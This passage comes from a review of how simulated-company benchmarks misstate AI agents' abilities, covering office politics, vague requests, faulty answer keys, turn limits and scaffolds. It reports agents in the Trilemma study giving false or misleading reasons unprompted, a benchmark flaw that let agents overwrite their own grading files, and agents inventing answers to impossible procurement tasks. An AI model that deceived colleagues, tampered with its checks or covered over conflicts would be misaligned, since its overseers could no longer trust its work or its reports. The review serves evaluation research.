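| Sales waits | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |

Sales and engineering each get $1 million more by waiting, whatever the other does. Both heads therefore wait, and the agent has no figures on Friday. Neither has to refuse, because each can write that one number is still missing, as a helpful but busy manager might. More reminders won't help, because they don't change what either head gains by waiting.

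The agent could remove the advantage of going second by promising to keep each request secret until it has both, but only if the heads trust it. It could also ask the finance director to announce that any department that submits late will get $4 million. By submitting on time, sales would then get $5 million if engineering also submits and $6 million if engineering waits. Both are more than $4 million, so both heads would submit. The agent can't impose this rule itself. It has to recognise that the delay is deliberate and know who can end it.

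Organisational politics might also cause a skilled human assistant to fail. Leaving politics out of a simulation can therefore inflate an agent's score without making the agent look better relative to a person, whose score would also be inflated. Comparing the two would require testing both with the same reluctant department heads.

### Tests with conflicting interests

Language models can play characters who conceal their motives. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company's message channels, where agents acting for four employees assign them to two projects. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in confidence that they want to avoid another employee, Bob, because of harassment and sexist comments. A valid assignment requires one of them to work with him. Another agent runs the discussion and keeps asking for reasons.

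Most runs ended without a valid staffing because neither agent gave way. Of 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, all running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the pairing. Of these, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as that their employee was better suited to the other project, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Giving characters private motives could therefore produce evasive colleagues in a simulated company.

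The failures do not show how often politics would stop real work, because Taraz and colleagues designed the conflict so that one side had to give way and told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else. In a real company, a manager might assign the work or deal with Bob's conduct.

Time limits can also make conflict look more damaging. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two agents negotiate a meeting time for different employees. In one condition, one agent is not allowed to give up its preferred time but can pressure the other, for example by filing a critical review of the employee it represents. In this condition, 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting. All of these runs had reached the limit of eight turns, while the study's other conditions allowed twelve, so some might have ended in agreement with more time.

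Designers can also give simulated people an open reason to resist. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the manager in a hiring negotiation earns 6,000 points for agreeing to a salary of $100,000 and none for $120,000. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), the player has to persuade an engineer with a new baby to accept the loss of promised remote work. In both cases, persuasion is the whole task. To estimate how much cooperative colleagues inflate agents' scores, researchers would have to give agents ordinary office tasks, such as collecting budget figures, once with cooperative colleagues and once with colleagues who gain from delay. No one seems to have made this comparison in a simulated company.

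### Who can decide

The finance director could end the delay because the company had given her the right to set the rules. Barres and colleagues use a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Different people can hold each kind. If only the director's deputy understands the accounts, the director may always approve what the deputy recommends. An agent that persuades the director but ignores the deputy may then not get the decision it wants.

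Of the 522 tests, 27 include authority, and it is always formal. Eleven of these rely on a written policy or set of rules, much as the approvers in EntCollabBench do. Such tests can show whether an agent gets the required approval, but not whether it can work out whose opinion matters when the organisation chart is misleading. This probably inflates scores for work that depends on persuading people.

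An agent's own standing is uncertain too. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent in live organisations whose human colleagues had to work out where it belonged in the hierarchy and what behaviour was appropriate. A department head who ignores a message from the finance director's assistant risks annoying the director. Ignoring an agent may be less risky, unless the director has made clear that it acts for her. A company can settle the agent's standing with an announcement, which is much cheaper than replacing an old finance system.

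### Colleagues who help

Real colleagues also volunteer help that would raise an agent's success rate. They notice a wrong total, mention that two departments merged last month, or finish a stalled job. Simulated colleagues seldom do any of this. They mostly answer questions, so an agent that doesn't know what to ask gets little help.

In an early version of TheAgentCompany, 41 of the 175 tasks involved simulated colleagues. Xu et al. found that most models struggled with tasks that used the chat system, even though the simulated colleagues were cooperative. In one task, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, but the agent stopped without contacting her. In a real office, Alex might have asked later how the conversation went, or Chen might have come over to say hello, but the benchmark's scoring treats the mistake as final.

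People sometimes correct an agent's mistake where a simulated customer goes along with it. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which an airline customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. The human customer repeatedly told the agent that it had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, was told that the reservation was for a different trip but asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway. This is a single example chosen to illustrate a pattern, but it suggests one way a less agreeable person could make an agent more successful.

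Real colleagues could help an agent more than they obstruct it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks with simulated colleagues. In a real company, obstruction makes it fail at 10 of those, leaving 40 completed and 60 failed. If colleagues rescue a quarter of the failures, the company gets 55 tasks done. The simulated score of 50% then falls between the 40% the agent achieves alone and the 55% it achieves with help. Nobody seems to have measured how often real colleagues would obstruct or rescue an agent on the tasks in a simulated company.

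Colleagues also have to be willing to help. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, the same agent behaviour built rapport with some people and immediately alienated others. Colleagues' interests probably matter more than whether they like the agent. Someone who needs the agent's report by Friday has a reason to correct it, while the two department heads have a reason to let the budget stall. Simulations with neutral, cooperative colleagues are therefore most likely to inflate scores for contested work, and may deflate them for routine work that everyone wants done.

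## Tasks: clear instructions and vague ones

Even a colleague who wants an agent to succeed can give it an unclear request. Managers leave out details that seem obvious to them or that they haven't decided yet. Requests in simulated companies are usually clearer because whoever writes one also has to write a way to grade the result.

An underspecified task leaves out information needed to do it the way the requester wants. People often call such tasks vague and group them with tasks that are difficult for other reasons.

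| Invented request | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|
| "Plan the cheapest routes for these 40 vans", with every stop, load and shift listed | Hard: nothing is missing, but the calculation is difficult |
| "List Tuesday's late orders" | Ambiguous: Tuesday could be the day of the order or the day it was due |
| "Choose ten suppliers to drop" | Underspecified: the manager hasn't said whether price or reliability matters more |
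| "Rewrite this contract clause", with all the facts and aims supplied | Needs expert judgement: only a lawyer can tell whether the new clause is good |

The categories overlap, because an ambiguous request is also underspecified if the context doesn't settle what it means. But they call for different remedies. A stronger model may solve the routing problem, while the supplier request needs an answer from the manager.

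The missing information may be in the company's files, the manager may know it, or the manager may not have decided. A test that gives the agent nobody to ask is still fair if the files contain the information, but if only the manager knows it, success depends mostly on lucky guesses.

### How grading selects clear tasks

The builders of an automatically graded test have to reword vague requests or discard them, as they do with questions about conflicting records. Given the supplier request, one agent might drop the ten most expensive suppliers and another the ten that deliver latest, and both would have done what the request asked. To keep the task, the builders could specify that late deliveries matter most.

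Throwing it out leaves the simulation with a smaller share of vague requests than the real job has, which is a task-mix effect. Adding the sentence makes choosing suppliers easier in the simulation than at work, which is an environment effect. (If one sorts tasks by clarity instead of subject, the added sentence turns a vague task into a clear one, and the whole difference counts as task mix.)

The same selection affects tests built from real work. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested an agent on 18 software jobs for which the original programmers had written automated tests. It acknowledges that such jobs may be more clearly defined than most.

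Training may widen the difference. Developers improve models by rewarding them for success on tasks that a program can check, so agents have probably had more practice at clear tasks than at vague ones. If so, a high score on clear tasks is weaker evidence of how well an agent would do the rest of the job.

Human graders can accept more than one good answer, but they are slow. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to compare one set of results (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

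### Cutting a bonus budget

Researchers can measure how much vagueness hurts agents' performance by giving them the same task with more and less information. Tomitsuka and colleagues did this for several tasks in Argo-Bench. In the most striking case, the simulated delivery platform had paid couriers $24.0 million in bonuses in 2024, and the agent had to decide where to cut $9.6 million.

The platform pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it offers when it is short of couriers. The shorter prompt left out this purpose. It also left out that the platform had randomly withheld bonuses in some zones and hours, which lets an analyst compare what happens with and without them.

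GPT-6 Astra found the holdout by itself. It estimated how many extra hours couriers worked because of the bonuses, and cut bonuses where each dollar added the fewest hours. Claude Opus 5.5 found that bonuses had little measurable effect on service but reduced surge pay, and it cut them where each dollar saved the least surge pay.

The grader ran each plan through the simulator to see how much surge pay would rise. With S for a plan's net saving after that rise, the score was

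100 × (S − S_uniform) ÷ (S_best − S_uniform),

limited to between 0 and 100. S_uniform is the saving from cutting every bonus by the same percentage, which requires no analysis. Plans that missed the $9.6 million target lost further points, but both models met it.

| Plan | Net saving | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage cut everywhere | $402,037 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −$86,281 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3,089,763 | 99 |
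| Best possible | about $3,116,000 | 100 |

Astra carefully analyzed the wrong question, and its plan would have cost the platform more in surge pay than it saved in bonuses. When the prompt stated what the bonuses were for and that a holdout existed, Astra scored 74.9. It had already found the holdout without help, so it had probably been missing the purpose of the bonuses.

Tomitsuka and colleagues ran both prompts with 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort (how long the model thinks). The longer prompt raised the mean score from 18.5 to 61.7. Scores rose for 41 combinations, fell for three and stayed the same for three.

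This is strong evidence that the missing sentences mattered in this scenario. The data, budget and grader stayed the same, and chance is very unlikely to have produced such a one-sided result, even though the 47 combinations come from only 14 models. It is weak evidence about vague requests in general, because the test covered one business problem, the longer prompt added two facts at once, and each combination ran once per prompt. The savings also depend on the simulator's assumptions about how surge pay responds.

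Other pairs of prompts in Argo-Bench gave quite different results.

| Task | What the longer prompt adds | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut bonuses | Their purpose and the holdout | 18.5 points | 61.7 points |
| Cut bonuses, by week | The same, plus the economics of minimum pay | 8.2 points | 39.4 points |
| Count orders refused because kitchens were full | Who refuses the order | 0 of 47 runs passed | 18 of 47 runs passed |
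| Find refund fraud among all restaurants | More hints about how it works | 15.5 points | 21.6 points |
| Find couriers with substituted identities | How the scheme works | 10.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Find couriers who steal orders | How the scheme works, its economics and a pointer to past cases | 32.0 points | 8.8 points |

The kitchen task was ambiguous, because either the platform or the restaurant can refuse an order. In one run, Opus 5.5 found the code for the platform's refusals but deliberately used the reasons restaurants had entered instead. Tomitsuka and colleagues judged the shorter prompt underspecified, so the 47 failures on it are weak evidence about the agents' ability.

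In the theft task, extra information did harm. The longer prompt included the claim that the platform's treatment of couriers it had warned earlier in the year showed how thieves and unlucky couriers each look. But of the 456 warned couriers the platform had not removed, 254 were stealing. In one run with this prompt, Astra counted couriers as thieves only if the platform had removed them or staff had confirmed a theft, so many of those it treated as honest were stealing. It trained several statistical models on these labels and caught none of the 78 thieves it was looking for. With the shorter prompt and the same reasoning effort, it checked where couriers had really delivered and caught 40.

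Real managers also give misleading advice, so a long request isn't always a clear one. The effect of leaving a sentence out of a request depends on whether it is true, whether it is relevant to the decision, and whether the agent could have inferred it.

### Professional work with less context

GDPval covers many more kinds of work than Argo-Bench. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on work they had done. Other professionals compare the model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks as precisely specified, with the full context in the prompt. On a public set of 220 tasks, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human work 47.6% of the time.

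Patwardhan and colleagues then shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They took out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, especially at working out the context.

This makes it less likely that the harm from vague requests is limited to courier bonuses. But the experiment tested only one model and removed several kinds of information together. Advice on how to approach a problem may save a capable model some effort, whereas a model can't always guess a formatting preference, and graders may mark it down for guessing wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues report no test in which people worked from the shortened prompts, so the drop doesn't show that models handle vagueness worse than professionals do.

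### Requests from seven companies

Shortening a clear prompt may not make it vague in the way real requests are. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead based *AlphaEval* on requests from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. They turned these into 94 tasks and tried to keep each one as vague as it had been at the company. They say that removing all the ambiguity would destroy what makes such work difficult.

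Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 64.41 out of 100, the highest of 14 combinations of model and agent product. The same model scored only 53.45 in another product. The table gives the average score for each field across all 14 combinations.

| Field | Tasks | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | 62.0 | Report on what became of well-funded AI start-ups |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 61.7 | Choose the cheapest parts that meet a written list of needs |
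| Software engineering | 11 | 56.3 | Build a poetry app from a 200-line description |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 55.8 | Write a market report from a start-up's business plan |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 38.6 | Calculate the permitted dates of visits in a clinical trial |
| Human resources | 11 | 30.0 | Choose six of 24 applicants to interview |

Lu and colleagues take the best score as evidence of a substantial gap between research tests and production work. The score doesn't measure that gap, because the test has no clear version of each task for comparison. An agent that scores 64 on the vague version of a task might score 90 with clear instructions, or only 66, because the missing 36 points reflect everything that makes the tasks difficult, including vague instructions.

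The differences in scores between fields don't match how vague the tasks are either. The poetry app came with a long description, yet software tasks scored lower on average than open-ended technology research. The clinical trial calculation is mostly hard and leaves little room for error, because a wrong date for the first visit makes all the later dates wrong. In procurement, where requests left some requirements unstated, Opus 4.6 scored as high as 88.09.

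Human resources is the clearest case of missing information. The task of choosing applicants combined checkable requirements, such as an internship of more than three months, with a "passion for cutting-edge technology". The grader compared the agent's choices with the company's real interview decisions. If the company also chose six of the 24, an agent picking at random would get 1.5 right on average, a score of 25%. The average human resources score of 30.0 covers other tasks too, but it suggests that agents did little better than chance at predicting these decisions.

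Another recruiter given only the same files might not have done much better. We can't tell how much of the low score comes from the agents and how much from the company's unstated preferences without knowing how often experienced recruiters would agree with the company.

Some failures would matter no matter how clear the request was. In procurement, agents met the stated goal but broke requirements that the company had taken for granted. When the requirements conflicted and no solution existed, most responses invented a best-effort answer, where a good employee would have reported the conflict to the manager.

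### Messy tasks and code that nobody would merge

METR has studied a broader property it calls messiness, which includes vague instructions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 16 features that real work often has, such as mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources and success that is hard to measure. Each feature adds one point to a task's messiness score.

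For each extra point of messiness, agents did about 8 percentage points worse than the tasks' length alone would predict. This is a correlation across different tasks, so other differences between them may explain some of it. The tasks were also fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 points with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so applying the same penalty to work that messy would be a guess.

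Agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. If that continues, a simulation with only tidy tasks will overstate how well agents do the whole job, but it may still show roughly how fast they are improving.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. METR's original results showed the length of task that models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the new results, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models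 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The difficulty in both cases is probably expert judgement more than missing instructions, since a model can do a task badly even when the instructions are clear.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is far messier than such tests. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its own research work, and 41 times Google's. The calculation compares an extrapolation with two companies' records of different tasks, so vagueness is only one of many possible explanations for the ratios.

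METR's studies of software avoid that problem by judging the same piece of work in two ways. They are directly relevant to simulated companies because TheAgentCompany has more software engineering tasks than any other kind. A bug report describes what is wrong, and automatic tests check whether the agent has fixed it. The project's maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and breaks nothing else, but they seldom put this in the bug report.

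METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI agents had written. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, an established test built from 500 real software issues. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The agents' approval rate was on average 24.2 points below their score on the automatic tests with this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. Roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests would not have been merged into the projects' code.

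Every change received both verdicts, so differences in the tasks can't explain the gap. Vague instructions can't explain all of it either, because maintainers rejected some changes for bugs that the tests had missed. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they also didn't hold missing tests against a change, though they would normally require them. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may have closed some of the gap.

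In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed. The original programmers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job, so a change that isn't ready to merge can still save someone nearly an hour.

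### Requesters who answer questions and review drafts

The agents in these experiments had one chance to get the work right and nobody to ask. An agent in a real company could ask what the courier bonuses were for. It could also submit a draft, learn what was wrong with it and try again. METR cautions against treating its result as a limit on what agents can do, partly because a human programmer would revise a rejected change. A test that gives agents requests as vague as real ones, but nobody to answer questions or give feedback, can therefore make them look worse than they are.

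Building AlphaEval itself required such conversations, in at least weekly meetings with each company over about a month. A clinical data company first asked for Word documents to be converted to JSON, a format for structured data. The meetings showed that the job also involved identifying the phases of a trial, extracting rules, matching them to fields on a form and checking that the results were consistent. The agents, by contrast, received a written request and some files.

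Argo-Bench gives a rough idea of how much one good question could raise an agent's score. Agents averaged 18.5 points when the prompt left out the purpose of the bonuses and the holdout, and 61.7 when it included them. If a manager were available to explain both, the average would probably fall in between, depending on how many agents asked. Testing with only the clear prompt would then overstate how well agents perform, and testing with only the vague one would understate it.

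To find out where in that range agents would fall, researchers would need a third version of the task, in which the agent gets the short prompt and can choose whether to question someone who knows the full one. Astra had no obvious reason to ask, because it could produce a complete plan without knowing that it had the wrong aim.

Reviewing drafts helps too, but it takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much, using their 220 public tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Let H be the first figure, R the second, M the time the model takes, and w the share of attempts that graders prefer to the human's work. If the professional tries the model once and does the task alone whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

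M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, M was under five minutes and w was 39.0%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the professional keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w, or about 291 minutes.

| Model | Share of attempts preferred | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
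| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Either method saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% here. Below that, as with GPT-4o, reviewing takes the professional more time than the model saves. These results are calculated from averages, not from observing people at work, and they leave out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

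The formula for repeated tries also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a professional would change the prompt after seeing what went wrong. Without such feedback, the assumption may be too optimistic for a vague task, because the same fact is missing every time.

Review works best when the fault is visible. A maintainer can see that a change has no documentation, and a manager can see that a report is in the wrong format. The fault in Astra's plan for the bonuses would have been harder to catch, because the plan removed the right amount of money and came with a careful statistical analysis. A manager who checked only that it met the budget would have approved it.

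## Features of simulated companies that lower agents' scores

Graders in simulated companies sometimes pass bad work, as a manager who approved GPT-6 Astra's bonus plan would have, but they also fail good work, which lowers scores. Agents may face broken tools, tight limits and a lack of help that few companies would impose on an employee. An obstacle makes a score too low only if it would be absent or smaller in a real company, so a failure caused by clumsy software doesn't count if the company's own software is just as clumsy.

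### Wrong answers in the answer key

The best measurements of faulty answer keys come from tests in which agents write database queries. For each question, a human annotator writes a reference query in SQL, and the agent passes if its query returns the same result. Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two of these tests in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. A language model first checked each question against the database and flagged suspected errors. Two researchers then judged each one independently, and the team looked for the same mistakes elsewhere.

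An audit found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%) whose reference queries were public. One Spider query swapped latitude and longitude. Seven questions could be passed only by stripping out quotation marks, a step the questions never mentioned. Spider's builders updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the error rate may have fallen.

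An error in the answer key doesn't always change whether an agent passes. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 agents. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. Part of the gain may come from clearer instructions, because the corrections included rewording 19 questions.

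When the annotation errors were corrected, twelve agents' scores rose and four fell. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Three agents moved nine places, one up and two down, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. One of the agents that lost points had made some of the same mistakes as the annotators, such as counting duplicates. Wrong answer keys can therefore undermine claims about how agents rank as well as claims about how high they score.

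BIRD and Spider are collections of databases, not simulated companies. Many simulated companies compute their answers from their own records, which prevents some annotation errors but not all. Corrections to WorkBench raised the old GPT-4's score by eight points. Styles and Miller found that ten of its email tasks displayed line breaks as typed code while the answer key contained real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten. Another task asked the agent to push back a meeting by two hours. The stored answer had the meeting end at 6:30 pm, although the instructions barred meetings after 6 pm, so the grader failed any agent that correctly refused.

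*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a test in which agents load and transform data, found similar faults. Some grading scripts rejected correct output, and some column descriptions were ambiguous. For 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the task produced the stored values.

### Faults that help weak agents and hurt strong ones

Faulty graders can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular tests. Seven had flaws in how they set up tasks, and seven had flaws in how they decided whether an agent had succeeded.

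An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent running GPT-4o. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing also passes. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software tasks, an agent could overwrite the files that checked its work and score 100% without solving anything.

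Zhu and colleagues also found a large underestimate of an agent's performance. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relies partly on live websites, and 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when those sites changed. They report that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. This is the largest possible loss, because it assumes the agent would otherwise have passed all 13 broken tasks, which make up 28% of the 46. Simulated companies that host their own software, as TheAgentCompany does, avoid this problem.

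The same test can have some faults that lower agents' scores and others that raise them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, repaired invalid tasks and stopped the grader from accepting empty or malformed output. Repairing the tasks substantially raised the scores of strong models, which the invalid tasks had capped, while the stricter grading substantially lowered the scores of small models.

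A simple model shows why the direction depends on the agent. Suppose that no agent can pass a share u of the tasks, every agent passes a share f for free, and an agent's true success rate is p. Its score is then

f + (1 − u − f)p.

This score is higher than p when p is below f ÷ (u + f), and lower when p is above it. In a made-up example where u is 10% and f is 6%, the dividing line is 37.5%. An agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time scores 22.8%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 81.6%. An uncorrected test that slightly overstated how well the agents of 2024 performed may therefore understate how well today's agents perform.

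### Facts and actions out of reach

A question with a correct stored answer is still unfair if the agent can't access the facts needed to answer it. Gruenbaum and colleagues compute every answer in Era by Eon from the generated company's own records. The answer to one early question relied on an internal identifier that linked recorded sales calls to customer contacts. That answer was correct, but the simulated call system gives participants its own identifiers, so an agent using it could never follow the link. Only the participants' email addresses appear in both the call system and the customer contact records.

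An audit caught the problem before the question could count against any agent. The audit rereads the facts behind the answers through the same tools that agents use and checks that they match the answer key. Tests without such an audit may contain questions that no agent can answer. For example, one kind of WorkBench task asked the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest or most tasks, but the search tool returned only five results and no other tool listed everyone.

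*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* measures how much missing tools can lower an agent's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same 330 ServiceNow tasks through different interfaces. It completed 11.5% with 83 ready-made tools and 73.6% with a command line that could reach ServiceNow's API directly.

The ready-made tools made 210 of the tasks impossible. For example, none of them could order from the company's catalogue or read a chart. On the other 120 tasks, Sonnet completed 24.2% with the tools and 75.8% with the command line. So missing tools explain only part of the gap between the tools and the command line. Many of the tools also let the agent fill in only some of a record's fields. Replacing them all with one general tool for API calls closed most of the gap.

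A simulated company that offered only those 83 tools would badly understate what Sonnet can do in ServiceNow. But the researchers used popular open-source tools, unmodified, because they wanted to test agents in realistic conditions. A company that connected its agent the same way would also get poor results, so the low score would not understate how the agent performs there.

### Limits on the length of a run

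Tests usually stop agents that take too long. In Era by Eon, each agent could use up to 25 turns and 40 tool calls per question, and each tool response could contain up to 8,000 characters. Gruenbaum and colleagues had nine models answer 33 questions three times each, which gave 891 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 561 | 63.0% |
| Wrong | 119 | 13.4% |
| Ended before an answer | 106 | 11.9% |
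| Refused a question that had an answer | 99 | 11.1% |
| Answer in an unusable format | 6 | 0.7% |

Accuracy was 63.0%, and it would have been 74.9% if all 106 runs that ran out of turns had gone on to a correct answer and the other results had stayed the same. The results don't show where in that range accuracy would fall without the turn limit, because an agent that runs out of turns may be one step from the answer or making no progress. Excluding the 106 runs gives 71.5%, but that is probably too high, since agents are more likely to run out of turns on hard questions.

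The limits may also have caused some of the wrong answers and refusals. An agent could read at most 320,000 characters, in forty responses of 8,000 characters each. Two of the hardest questions for all nine models were to find the longest recorded call and to add up the time spent on all calls. Both may require the agent to go through every call record. Either tight limits or careless counting would produce low scores on such questions.

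Limits can also change which model scores higher. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer in every run and scored 69.7%. Claude Opus 5 gave no usable answer in 21 of its 99 runs and scored 67.7%, so three more correct answers would have given it the higher score.

Rerunning the same questions with a higher turn limit would measure the cap's effect directly. A cap of 25 turns seems low for office work. In the 2025 results that Xu and colleagues report for TheAgentCompany, the best agent took an average of 27 steps per task, so the same cap would have stopped at least some of its runs. But a high limit doesn't guarantee high scores. Tomitsuka and colleagues allow 500 turns in Argo-Bench, and the best agent still solved only about a third of the tasks. Companies also have a reason to limit turns, because they pay for every step an agent takes.

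### Interfaces and scaffolds

The welcome pop-up that stopped an agent in TheAgentCompany appeared in ownCloud, where the company keeps its office files. The OpenHands scaffold read web pages as text, and its agent failed to click the "x" to close the pop-up. Xu and colleagues found that this blocked progress on many ownCloud tasks, though they don't say how many. OWL RolePlay, which used images of the pages, had less trouble with the pop-up but clicked on the wrong things more often.

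An employee would close the pop-up once, and a company that deployed the agent could turn it off beforehand. These failures are real limits of a 2024 scaffold, but they are weak evidence of whether the model could have done the office work that the pop-up blocked.

AlphaEval, by Lu and colleagues, shows more clearly how much the scaffold matters. It tested the same models in several commercial products, with scores out of 100.

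| Product | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 39.47 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | Not tested |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 |
| Codex | 53.45 | 47.59 |

In AlphaEval, Claude Code was the best product for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.2. Three runs of the best combination gave an uncertainty of less than two points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of 11 and 15 points. A test that runs every model in one scaffold can therefore understate some models much more than others. AlphaEval's tasks come from real companies' requests, so its results are evidence about scaffolds in general rather than a fault of simulation. They are still relevant to lowered scores because a company can choose the product that suits its model, while most tests fix the product in advance.

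A company can also adapt the scaffold to its own systems. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) automated this process on three tests of simulated business work. A coding agent read the records of failed runs, proposed a change to the scaffold, and kept the change only if scores improved on other tasks whose contents it couldn't see. The model stayed the same, and the rules banned stored answers. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, including its gain on a further set of tasks not used in the process.

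| Test | Original scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Gain on unused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing system failures (ITBench) | 40.0% | 75.0% | 31.7 points |
| IT service work (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 23.3% | 43.7% | 15.1 points |
| Finance work (AutomationBench) | 57.1% | 83.2% | 29.3 points |

These are large gains, and the same adapted scaffolds helped every other model that Esakkiraja and colleagues tried. Some of the changes repaired faults in the interface. For example, the server for the IT service tasks rejected requests with empty fields, so the new scaffold removed those fields first. Other changes taught the agent local rules, such as updating a problem's priority together with its impact and urgency, or gave it a date calculator. The results don't show how much each kind of change contributed.

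Scores from generic scaffolds probably understate agents' abilities most for companies willing to tailor a scaffold to their own work. Those companies would need many tasks with known answers, because the tailoring used about half of each test's tasks. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells business software, but scores also rose on the unused tasks, so the scaffolds are unlikely to have just memorised the tests.

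### Starting every task as a newcomer

Even a well-adapted agent usually starts each test task with no memory of the last one. Argo-Bench's agents are therefore new to the company in each of its 210 tasks, whereas a human analyst would remember what they had learned from earlier work. Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that companies with mature data warehouses make up for the oddities in their data with shared definitions and what their staff know. Argo-Bench gives its agents neither.

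Restoring some memory usually helps, but the benefit varies widely. Notes added 31 points in Suresh and colleagues' database experiment. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, where the tasks were more varied, an agent's own notes added 5.3 points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab. Each of these three gains comes from a single pass through the tasks in a fixed order, and a single score has a standard error of two to three points, so none of them is certain on its own.

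Cost fell more strikingly, from an average of $0.78 per task to $0.44 on ServiceNow, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how the system worked. Most of its notes recorded pitfalls, such as which API field corresponds to a label on the screen. Such notes might also make an agent less likely to hit a turn limit.

Memory can lower agents' performance if nobody maintains it. *Hippo* (2026) describes agents that kept adding lessons from past tasks without merging or revising them. Their performance improved at first, then fell below that of agents with no memory. Most simulated companies give agents no memory, so this lowers scores only relative to deployments that manage memory well.

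There is less evidence on human help. Argo-Bench's two bonus prompts provide only slight evidence of its value, and no one seems to have run a whole simulated company both with and without a knowledgeable person available.

### Keeping only the tasks that models fail

A test that every agent passes can't be used to compare agents, so its builders have a reason to discard tasks that current models can do. Discarding those tasks lowers the average score without making any remaining task harder.

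Suppose a company has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones (these numbers are invented). Agent A completes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. The builders run A once on every task and keep only those it fails, which leaves an average of 5 easy tasks and 35 hard ones. When A tries these 40 tasks again, it completes an average of 4.5 easy ones and 10.5 hard ones, or 37.5%. Agent B completes 70% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones.

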